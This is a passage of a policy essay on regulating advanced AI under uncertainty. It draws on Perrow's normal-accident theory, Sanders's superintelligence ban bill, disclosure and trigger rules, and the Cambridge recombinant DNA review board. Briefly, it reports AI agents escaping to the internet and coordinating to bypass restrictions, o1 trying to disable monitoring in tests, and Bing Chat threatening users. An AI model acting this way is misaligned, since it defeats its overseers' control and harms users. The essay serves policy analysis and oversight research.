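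A permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities in most fields, meets fewer of the conditions. The probabilities are just as unreliable, but society might lose a great deal from the ban. Representative Jimmy Patronis, a Florida Republican, expects AI to cure cancer, and even Bernie Sanders, the ban's chief advocate in the Senate, says that AI can benefit health care and research. Weaker systems might deliver most of those benefits, in which case society would lose less, but nobody can be sure that they would.

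The ban's supporters must also show that every alternative is unacceptable, including continued development under strict tests and licences. People who trust the tests will reject that claim. A ban in one country could also have an unacceptable outcome if a rival country built the system instead. Gardiner's conditions therefore support testing on most views of AI, but they support a ban only for people who are already pessimistic about controlling a superintelligent system.

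*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner found the essence of precaution. It argues that the varied habits of careful navigators fit people's intuitions better than a single principle does, and that nobody can rank those habits from weak to strong. Even if this is right, Gardiner's conditions remain useful for comparing two proposals.

### Accidents that nobody foresaw

Sunstein, Posner and Gardiner all treat ignorance as something decision-makers have to work around. The American sociologist Charles Perrow thought complexity was itself a source of danger. He set out this theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

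Parts fail in every large system, and engineers plan for single failures. But in some systems the parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not intend and the operators cannot see. Perrow called this interactive complexity. It allows two or three small failures to combine into an event that nobody has planned for. If the system also has no slack, a condition Perrow called tight coupling, each step sets off the next before the operators can work out what is wrong. Perrow concluded that a system with both properties will have a serious accident sooner or later, however good its staff. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system works, not because they are common.

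At Three Mile Island, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the valves on their pipes shut after maintenance. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to release it but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. Another instrument suggested that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply while the core was losing its coolant. Each failure was minor, and the valve and its light were there for safety. Perrow therefore doubted that more safety devices would solve the problem, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

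OpenAI's July 2026 accident has something in common with this. More than 1,000 of its AI agents got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to bypass the company's restrictions, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Tests on a single agent would probably not have shown what a thousand would do together. The comparison is imperfect because valves do not coordinate with one another, as the agents did.

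If Perrow is right, lawmakers who call a technology too complex to regulate have drawn the wrong conclusion, because the systems that are hardest to understand are also the most likely to fail in unexpected ways. His theory also implies that examiners cannot list combinations of failures that the designers missed. Examiners can still find out how much slack a system has, for instance whether staff can stop it, how long that takes and who would notice that something was wrong.

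Perrow wanted society to do more than examine the most dangerous technologies. He thought it should restrict some genetic research, and should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power because better management could not make them safe enough. For chemical plants and airlines, he was content with improvements.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for decades with very few serious accidents. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear plant and the flight decks of naval aircraft carriers. On the carriers they found constant training, duplicate checks and a habit of reporting mistakes. Orders normally came from the top, but in a crisis authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could halt a landing. Perrow had thought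 this combination impossible, because he believed that a complex system needs people on the spot who are free to improvise, while a tightly coupled one needs strict central control.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the records of America's nuclear forces. The forces had never set off a weapon by accident, which seemed to support the Berkeley researchers, but Sagan found a series of near-accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm there into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer stopped them on the runway. Sagan concluded that luck had contributed to the good record and that the military had often failed to learn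 from its mistakes.

The organisations that impressed the Berkeley group had years of practice with equipment they understood well. AI companies replace their models within months and don't fully understand them, so they have had little chance to become reliable in the same way. The Berkeley research is an answer to Perrow's pessimism, but it is no argument against scrutiny, because a company can let its training and reporting slip and an outsider can check whether it has. If the inspection goes well, the Berkeley researchers would have grounds to let the work continue, while Perrow might still want it stopped.

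### From compulsory audits to a permanent ban

People who cite catastrophe as a reason to act on AI in 2026 disagree about what to do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). He had told a Senate hearing in 2023 that a new agency should license AI providers, and that developers should have to withdraw any system that broke into other computers or copied itself. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, supports mandatory audits for every developer of frontier models because more powerful models are harder to oversee. Her position is closest to the numbered argument, which supports only examination.

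In September, Representatives Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed technical standards that would let organisations identify every AI agent on their networks and cut off suspicious ones. Some company leaders want more regulation than this. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote on November 30 that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself. A campaign group called Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws.

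Sanders, a Vermont independent, goes furthest. Gizmodo reports that earlier in 2026 he proposed a moratorium on new data centres until Congress met conditions that included government review of AI systems before release. On September 3 he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

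The bill would stop work on advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Superintelligence would remain illegal after that, whatever the reviews found. Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face what *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, calls the "corporate death penalty". The pause is a severe way to make examination come first, but justifying the permanent ban also requires the premise that no examination could ever show a superintelligent system to be safe.

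The bill also defines superintelligence more broadly than usual, to include systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and Brockman said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the ban might apply to a product already on sale. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities had gone too far. An audit requirement would depend less on that judgement, because auditing a harmless model by mistake would do little damage.

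Sanders defended the bill in a Senate speech on December 2 and plans to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January. Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* quotes him as saying, "I am not an expert. But I do listen to the experts." Representative Ralph Norman, a South Carolina Republican, had taken the opposite view in September. Asked whether Congress should act before the end of the year, he said, "It's too complex a subject. You've got to understand it."

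### The risks of being careful

Sanders acknowledged that the experts' fears might prove misplaced, but said he would rather be safe than sorry. Sunstein (2003) had attacked this reasoning two decades earlier in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. Strong versions of the precautionary principle call for regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein calls this "literally paralyzing", because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. A rule against all unproven risks would forbid a ban on advanced AI as well as the technology itself, since the ban might delay a cure for a disease or let a less careful country take the lead.

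Sunstein's objection does not apply to every kind of precaution. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) finds the weakest version of the precautionary principle quite sensible, since it only denies that uncertainty is an excuse for inaction. *Laws of Fear* recommends replacing the strong version with a narrow Anti-Catastrophe Principle for the most serious risks, together with close attention to costs and benefits.

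Defenders of precaution add that the risks of acting and of not acting are often unequal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* gives the example of saving energy to avoid drilling offshore oil wells. Drilling risks an irreversible disaster, while saving energy risks almost nothing. Testing AI models is similar. A tester might leak a trade secret or delay a useful product, but society could recover from either. False reassurance is a more serious risk. Officials might let a dangerous model through because it passed a poor test, so they should treat a pass as weak evidence of safety. The risks are much closer to equal for a ban, because either imposing it or forgoing it could cause large losses.

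### Companies that ask for rules

Critics also question the motives of the people raising the alarm. Prior reports that Representative Brad Knott, a North Carolina Republican, said he was "very skeptical" of large companies that turn to the government to hold back their rivals. Downing asked why executives who fear their own technology don't stop building it, and concluded that "there's something else going on there".

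Economists have long known this can happen. Bruce Yandle's 1983 article "Bootleggers and Baptists" gives the classic account. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. There is at least circumstantial evidence for the suspicion in AI. The Next Web reports that in September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules based on requirements it said it already met, while a political fund financed by its president was spending against state regulation. Such rules would cost OpenAI little but could be expensive for a new competitor.

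But a warning can be true even if a company profits from it, and many of the people giving this one do not stand to profit. When Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators that month, he invited Hinton; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the July attack. No company was due to speak. Sanders's own bill would make the main ambition of large developers a crime, so it is hard to see how they would gain from it.

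One answer to Downing's question is that a company that stops alone may only lose its place to one that continues. Altman and Brockman gave this as their reason for wanting shared standards. The day after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, unveiled a large new model that anyone can download and modify. This answer would be more convincing if the companies had kept their earlier promises. In September, before Anthropic's delay, Sanders's office said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and that none had taken meaningful steps to do so.

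How much weight the suspicion deserves depends on the measure. A licence that only rich companies can afford would protect them from competition, as Americans for Prosperity warned in 2023. A hearing or a demand for internal records does not, and an audit requirement can exempt small developers, as the FRONTIER Act does. If OpenAI's critics are right about its motives, Congress has a reason to ask people outside the industry to write the tests and to avoid copying the company's proposed standards.

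## The case for examining now and restricting later

A third position shares the other two's premise that nobody yet knows enough about AI to write good restrictions. Its holders argue that the first laws should therefore aim to produce that knowledge. Developers would have to make disclosures, file reports and submit to tests now, and restrictions would follow if the findings justified them.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) base this position on the distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues concede that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules,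 but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because a government that knows little has the most to gain from records and tests.

Casper and colleagues were answering a demand for "evidence-based" AI policy. Governor Gavin Newsom of California had used similar language in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Casper and colleagues object that a government that waits for evidence will get a skewed sample of it, because companies choose what to publish and researchers study what they can easily measure.

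Newsom also commissioned a report from scholars at Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify" but endorsed no particular bill. It argued that developers know their own models best, so the government should draw on their knowledge and have outsiders check it. The report also counted simulations, predictions and historical comparisons as evidence, arguing that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage.

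By mid-2025 both groups were recommending much the same first steps, although Casper and colleagues had criticised an earlier article led by Rishi Bommasani. They said its proposed milestones were too vague to act on and that it had failed to disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies that AI rules might affect. A general note about unlisted affiliations was later added to the article.

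### What tobacco and oil companies knew

Bommasani and colleagues rest part of their case on two industries that misled the public about their products. In the 1950s, researchers published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Tobacco companies confirmed the harm in their own studies while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty, and one executive wrote that "doubt is our product". The first federal rule, in 1966, required a single line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies' evidence became public only after decades of lawsuits, and a 1998 settlement then required them to pay an estimated $200 billion or more over 25 years.

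The oil industry received a warning in 1968, when a study commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. Exxon's researchers later modeled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. An engineer told the Institute's own task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later, in 1980, the Institute published a booklet that played down the danger.

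Independent scientists had reached similar conclusions to the two industries about smoking and the climate, so the public mainly lacked proof that the companies privately agreed. An AI developer can hide more, because outsiders cannot repeat its tests on a model it has not released. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because tobacco executives denied the danger, while the heads of AI companies often speak about it publicly. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not attributing the older industries' motives to AI companies. They conclude that a company with money at stake should not be the only judge of its product's safety. They also admit that disclosure alone is not enough, because tobacco companies confused smokers even after independent studies had appeared.

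### What each instrument brings to light

A published safety plan shows which dangers a company takes seriously and how it intends to deal with them. Few companies volunteer much information. Bommasani and colleagues cite an index that scored 14 major developers on openness in 2024. The average scores were 47 percent for risks, 31 percent for efforts to reduce them, and 15 percent for how people were using the models.

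Casper and colleagues add that companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Lawyers warn them that an opponent may one day read an engineer's worried email to a jury. In Grimshaw v. Ford, a 1981 case over a fire in a Ford Pinto, internal documents helped the plaintiffs win. If the law requires every developer to keep records and lets courts compare those records across developers, a company can no longer protect itself by staying silent.

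Incident reports cover what goes wrong after release. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published an account of the technical and management decisions that led to it, so other developers could not learn from them. Aviation has a better system. NASA collects confidential reports of safety incidents for the aviation regulator, so pilots can describe their mistakes to an agency that has no power to punish them. Such a system depends on someone noticing the incident, and nobody at OpenAI noticed the one involving the German wiki.

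Whistleblower protection helps reveal what a company has decided to keep quiet. Most existing protections cover reports of lawbreaking, so an engineer who reveals that her employer released a model without the tests its own safety policy required might have no protection, because the company broke no law. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider also protecting good-faith warnings about risk, and perhaps covering contractors as well as employees.

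Outside testers look for faults that a developer has missed or would rather not find. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, gave OpenAI's o1 model information suggesting that the company was monitoring it and would shut it down if it pursued its goal. In 5 percent of trials the model tried to disable the monitoring. Many other researchers could do similar work, but developers' terms of service often forbid the necessary techniques, such as tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a legal safe harbour for this kind of research. Readers of a test report also need to know how long the testers had the model, who paid them and whether they were free to publish bad results.

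Casper and colleagues list fifteen measures of this kind, including registers of the largest models and records of how a developer would shut a system down. In February 2025 they judged that the United States had fully adopted one of the fifteen, a national institute to study AI.

### From a trigger to a consequence

A government could collect all this information and do nothing with it, which some scholars call "transparency washing". A trigger-based rule guards against this by fixing the response in advance, so that if a test shows a certain ability, the developer must take certain steps. Legislators who disagree about whether or when AI will become dangerous can still agree on such a rule, because the sceptics expect that it will never be triggered.

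Anthropic committed to applying a set of safeguards, called ASL-3, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in late February 2025, it reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need these safeguards. After testing that model, Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model needed them. Anthropic released it in May with the safeguards in place, including filters to block help with such weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

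Doubt about whether Claude Opus 4 was dangerous was enough for Anthropic to act without proof, so the burden of an inconclusive test fell on the developer. Its engineers had also had three months to prepare since the warning in February.

But Anthropic chose the trigger, ran the tests, judged the results and could rewrite the rule. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) cites a finding by Bengio and colleagues that voluntary frameworks like this one differ in their thresholds and enforceability. There is limited evidence that they work in practice.

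Banking shows what can happen when regulators rely on a company's own assessment. Under Basel II, a 2004 international agreement on bank regulation, banks used their internal risk ratings to calculate how much capital they needed to absorb losses. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, notes in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014) that even the most advanced of these methods proved inadequate in the financial crisis that began in 2007. A trigger written into law could at least require someone other than the developer to run the tests and judge the results.

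### Laws that expire unless Congress renews them

Romano blames the failure of bank regulation on the unpredictable ways financial firms adapt to each new rule, not on ignorant politicians. The Basel negotiators were experts who usually took years over their work, yet they encouraged banks across the world to hold the same mortgage investments, which then collapsed together. AI developers can adapt too, for instance by training a model just below a legal threshold.

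Romano's main subject is the laws that Congress passes after a financial crisis. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, a postscript to her essay, describes how Congress repeatedly acts before anyone knows what caused the crisis and adopts ready-made proposals that fit the problem badly. The resulting law is then very hard to repeal. Romano thinks Congress would do better to wait for a shared understanding of the crisis, but she does not expect it to.

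Her remedy is a sunset clause, under which the law expires after five or six years unless Congress renews it. By then legislators can see what the law has done. Since they may be tempted to renew it without reviewing its effects, she would put the criteria for judging the law into the statute itself and pay a panel of independent experts to apply them. If congressional committees ignored the panel's recommendation, the recommendation would go to a vote automatically. She would also let regulators grant exemptions and try different rules on a small scale, so that the panel could compare the results.

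John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, objected that the finance industry would capture these reviews, and that agencies correct bad laws over time anyway. Romano replied that unions, pension funds and trial lawyers also lobby, and that public hearings are harder for an industry to dominate than an agency's routine work. As for correcting bad laws, Congress took eight years to exempt just the smallest companies from a costly audit requirement it had imposed in 2002.

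Sunset clauses have a mixed record. Thirty-five American states adopted them for government agencies in the late 1970s. The resulting reviews closed some minor agencies and improved others, but many states lost interest because of the time and expense. According to the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, most of the gains probably came early, before agencies learned how to survive a review.

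Romano wants laws to expire automatically because repeal has to get through both chambers of Congress and past the president, which makes bad laws hard to remove. But renewal faces the same obstacles, so a deadlocked Congress could let a good law expire by doing nothing. If that law required AI incident reports, its expiry would also cut off the evidence for the next review. A compulsory review without automatic expiry avoids this, though Congress could then ignore the findings.

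*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends planned revision as the default for every emerging technology. It borrows an idea from the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, who in 2004 described regulation as itself a technology, with benefits and side effects. Wiener and the economist Lori Bennear also distinguish two ways to build revision into a rule. An agency can review the rule on a schedule and use its judgement, as American law requires every five years for air-quality standards, or the rule can adjust automatically when a measurement crosses a set threshold. Automatic adjustment is quicker, but it will produce a bad rule if the measurement is flawed.

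### Whether disclosure leads to heavier rules

Many people who would rather wait see disclosure as the first step towards control. They expect alarming reports to put officials under pressure to act, and injured customers to use the same reports in court. Casper and colleagues agree that regulation and liability do expand in this way. They answer that any restrictions that follow from disclosure will have been adopted because lawmakers found the evidence persuasive, and that a democracy should not need protection from information about the products it uses.

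This reply depends on officials being able to interpret what they receive, which Dickinson and Frazier doubted. It also does not address the fact that reporting duties tend to pile up whether or not anyone learns from them. Regular reviews would help with this second problem, since a regulator would struggle to justify asking for a report again if it could not show what it had done with the last one.

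The burden on small firms is a separate worry. A large developer already produces most of the relevant documents for its own use, but a start-up may have nobody to write them. The usual answer is to exempt companies below a threshold of spending or computing power. Dickinson and Frazier warned that such thresholds gradually come to cover ordinary models, but the harm depends on what the rule requires of companies above the threshold. A company wrongly covered by a registration rule fills in some unnecessary forms, a burden that Casper and colleagues consider negligible beside the risks, whereas a licensing rule could keep its product off the market. Bommasani and colleagues would let policymakers change both the metric and the cutoff when the metric stops working.

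They also claim that AI companies currently disclose so little that they could reveal more with almost no harm to privacy, security or trade secrets. This is plausible for general descriptions of risks and safety practices, which rivals often know about already. It becomes less plausible as the law requires more detail, and they don't estimate how much detail would start to cause harm.

### Triggers that come too late

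People who fear a catastrophe have the opposite complaint, that a trigger may be too high or take effect too late. A company that writes its own trigger has a commercial reason to set it high. Tests may also miss the ability they are meant to detect. If abilities improve quickly, a model may become dangerous between tests.

Developers can allow for some of this by setting an alarm below the danger level. Google defined a critical level for cyberattacks as a model that could make serious attacks about ten times cheaper, and set an early-warning threshold below it. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the lower threshold in 2025, and Google said that a revision within the next few months might reach the critical level. The alarm works only if the gap between the two levels is wider than the progress made between tests, and nobody can be sure of that in advance. Xavier would therefore add triggers based on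 incidents, so that a pattern of misuse would bring in stricter controls even for a model that had passed its tests.

The trigger also has to apply early enough in a model's development, because one that applied only at release would have missed the OpenAI system that escaped during testing in July 2026. Bommasani and colleagues had argued a year earlier that oversight should extend to models companies use internally. They pointed out that biosafety rules cover laboratory research whether or not anyone plans to release a product.

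Revising rules in light of experience works poorly for a disaster that happens once. For this reason, *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* treats extreme risks separately. It recommends that regulators specify the worst outcomes and work through how they might arise before there is any sign of them. This can help regulators choose better triggers, but only for dangers that someone has imagined.

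The third position therefore depends on there being some warning before AI does irreparable harm. Casper and colleagues themselves cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, to show that a clean record can be misleading. But engineers had found damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights, and an outsider with access to their reports could have seen the danger. Someone who expects the first AI catastrophe to come without such warning signs has a reason to want restrictions in place beforehand.

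## Can non-specialists examine a complex technology?

The engineers' reports on the space shuttle would have warned an outsider only if the outsider could understand them. Many of the politicians who would have to read similar reports from AI companies have barely used AI. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) found more than two dozen members of Congress and governors who said they had never used it or rarely did. When the reporters asked Senator Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican who chairs the Armed Services Committee, he said, "Heavens no." Other politicians use AI every day, and Representative Don Beyer, a 76-year-old Virginia Democrat, went back to university to study machine learning.

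Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, was among those who did not use AI. He said through a spokesperson, "You don't need to do drugs like heroin to know they should be regulated." His critics come from both parties. Rob Flaherty, a Democratic strategist, said that understanding what AI can do is essential to deciding how to respond to it. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said that experience using AI helps when writing laws about it.

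Pallone's comparison doesn't fully support his argument. Legislators who had never taken heroin could regulate it because doctors, chemists and coroners told them what it did to people, so the example shows that politicians without direct experience still need other people's evidence. Flaherty's point is strongest for everyday products. A senator who has watched a chatbot invent a court case will ask better questions about lawyers who use chatbots. But using a chatbot at home doesn't teach anyone how a thousand AI agents behave inside a company's test environment. To learn that, a daily user depends on records and testers as much as Pallone does.

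Laypeople's questions can still draw out useful answers. At a House roundtable in April 2026, Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked a panel of experts whether the country might be engineering its own destruction. Robert Atkinson, who founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He then urged the government to fund safety research, because "we need to know a lot more about how the models work", according to Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Crane's question thus led a sceptic to acknowledge how little anyone knows, but a short roundtable gives members no way to check what they hear.

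### Scientists who stopped their own experiments

Genetic engineering provides the fullest test of what laypeople can do with more time. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a gene out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Bacteria were convenient carriers because they copy the foreign gene each time they divide. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to insert DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a species of bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and settled in people.

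In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in which they asked researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment, although no accident had happened. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would insert genes from animal viruses. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of American biomedical research, to write guidelines and run experiments to measure the hazard. Several signatories were delaying their own work, which made it hard to dismiss the warning as self-serving.

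About 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in California. By then, as Scheffler (2025) explains in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, they were discussing the conditions under which recombinant DNA research should go ahead rather than whether it should. They agreed to match the safeguards to the estimated hazard of each experiment, and NIH released guidelines based on this idea on June 23, 1976. Physical containment ranged from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed laboratory fit for the deadliest germs. Biological containment meant working with weakened strains unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

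The guidelines bound only researchers who took NIH money, and most members of the committee that drafted them were biomedical scientists. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, had told the Asilomar participants in an open letter that such decisions "cannot be made without public participation". The group gave its reasons at more length in *Dealing With Experts* (1977). It argued that scientists gain publications, posts and esteem from fast progress, so their personal risks and benefits differ from those of most working people.

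### The Cambridge citizens' board

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In February 1976 it announced a public meeting about the plan in the classified advertisements of a local paper. It described the work as a renovation and didn't mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. Some Harvard biologists objected to the laboratory. In June a weekly newspaper put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover, and a secretary showed the article to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been quarrelling with the university for years.

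Vellucci called a hearing for June 23, the day NIH released its guidelines. In a recording from MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, he told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room, himself included, were laypeople who didn't understand the scientists' abbreviations. At a second hearing on July 7, the city council voted five to four for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also voted to set up a review board.

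The city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose the panel's members. A letter to the council explains why he rejected two obvious designs (City of Cambridge, 1976). He thought a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would spend its time fighting over the neutral ones. A panel of biologists would be hard to fill fairly, because scientists disagreed and almost anyone who knew the subject had already taken a position. Lawmakers who want to leave AI to its developers face the same difficulty. Sullivan instead chose residents "from different walks of life".

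The eight people who completed the review included Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor who became chairman; William LeMessurier, a structural engineer; a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital; a former city councillor; and a nurse who was also a social worker. Cambridge Day notes that none had done biological research, but some had relevant backgrounds. One was a doctor certified in infectious diseases. Another, Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University, sympathised with Science for the People and later wrote a history of the controversy.

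The board could hire scientific consultants, subject to Sullivan's approval, and ask for laboratory designs and for reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sullivan asked it to consider practical questions, such as what would happen in a fire and how anyone would know whether researchers were following the rules. Its members met twice a week for four months and ran the inquiry like a jury, listening to each side in turn. Few members of Congress could give that much time to one technical question. The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

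The board said it applied the standard of a criminal court, with safety to be proved "beyond all reasonable doubt", but its conclusion did not fit that standard. *One city's concern*, a press report from the time, says the board found that neither the risks nor the advantages of the research were properly known. The board still let the research go ahead, on conditions. In practice, it had answered the easier question of whether the precautions were good enough for work to continue while scientists learned more.

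In January 1977 the members unanimously recommended allowing P3 experiments under the NIH guidelines, with some added requirements. The city would set up its own committee to supervise the universities' committees, researchers would have their health monitored, and every P3 experiment would have to use a strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside the laboratory. The council made almost all of the recommendations law in February and prohibited P4 work. The city's rules also required safety training and put laboratory technicians on the universities' committees, according to the National Library of Medicine. The moratorium had been extended twice and had lasted seven months.

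The requirement for a weakened strain shows how well the board's members had learned the subject. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought it excessive and said the board's rules would be safe enough for P4 experiments. Hayes, a businessman, replied that NIH might later allow some P4 experiments in P3 laboratories, so the board wanted one more barrier that caused researchers little trouble. The idea came from a University of Michigan study, as Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually*, but Hayes still gave a sound reason for it when a leading biochemist objected. Despite his reservation, Meselson praised the board's work, as did George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research.

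Praise from both sides suggests that the inquiry was fair, but not that the board could have recognised a serious danger, since this one turned out to be small. According to Cambridge Day, the scientists who favoured the research had better data but also a more polished argument, and a lay jury may find it hard to tell which of the two persuaded it. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, told The Harvard Crimson that people worried too much about accidents and that nearly everyone ignored deliberate misuse such as bioterrorism. The scientists at Asilomar had also left weapons out of their discussions, so the board seems to have picked up this omission from the experts.

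### Relaxing the rules

The 1976 guidelines required NIH to review new findings periodically. NIH's advisers considered relaxing the guidelines at a public meeting in December 1977, which Carlson and Goldhaber (1977) covered in *Recombinant DNA*. By then, tests suggested that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not establish itself in the human gut. In 1979 government scientists reported an experiment of the kind the 1974 letter had asked for. They gave mice bacteria that carried the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice. The bacteria hardly ever infected the mice with polyoma, although tiny doses of the virus itself did so easily.

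NIH loosened its guidelines at the start of 1979 and again several times in the early 1980s, until most experiments needed no special containment. The first revision was slow because the guidelines called for reviews but set out no clear procedure for changing the rules, so a proposal to relax them could look like an attempt to break them. Even with this delay, the episode probably set research back by no more than two or three years. Cambridge did not have to judge each change itself. A later version of its ordinance, *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022), adopts the federal guidelines and any amendments.

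Some scientists found even a short delay harmful to their work. After the ordinance passed, David Baltimore, an MIT virologist who had signed the 1974 letter, complained that it forbade work NIH allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." Harvard's biologists had to borrow bench space elsewhere. But Harvard's new P3 laboratories would not have been ready before May or June of 1977, so the moratorium set the university back little.

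Companies came to value the rules. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology firms, looked for an American site in 1980 and chose Cambridge partly because, as one of its executives wrote, "the battle has been fought" there. In neighbouring Somerville, which had never examined the subject, a rival, the Genetics Institute, met 200 suspicious residents. One of its founders offered to swallow anything the laboratory made, but the residents were unmoved and the company gave up the site. By 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had rules on recombinant DNA, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. Much of that concentration is due to Harvard and MIT, but Scheffler makes a good case that settled local rules also helped.

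Residents also noticed a problem with the sewers that the biologists had missed. When the review board met again to question Biogen, it learned that many buildings near the company's site used wooden sewer pipes more than a hundred years old, which leaked into basements. Nobody could say whether the laboratory would connect to them. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before releasing it. In June 1982 one of its technicians mistakenly poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The company said the bacteria were harmless, but the board members had been right to ask about the drains, which they could do without a biology degree.

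### Two judges and a case about lead

In 1976, the year Cambridge set up its review board, American judges were also arguing about their own competence. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act let the agency control a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health. People absorb lead from food, water, paint and air, and no single study could isolate the harm from exhaust fumes. Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, argued that the agency had not proved its case.

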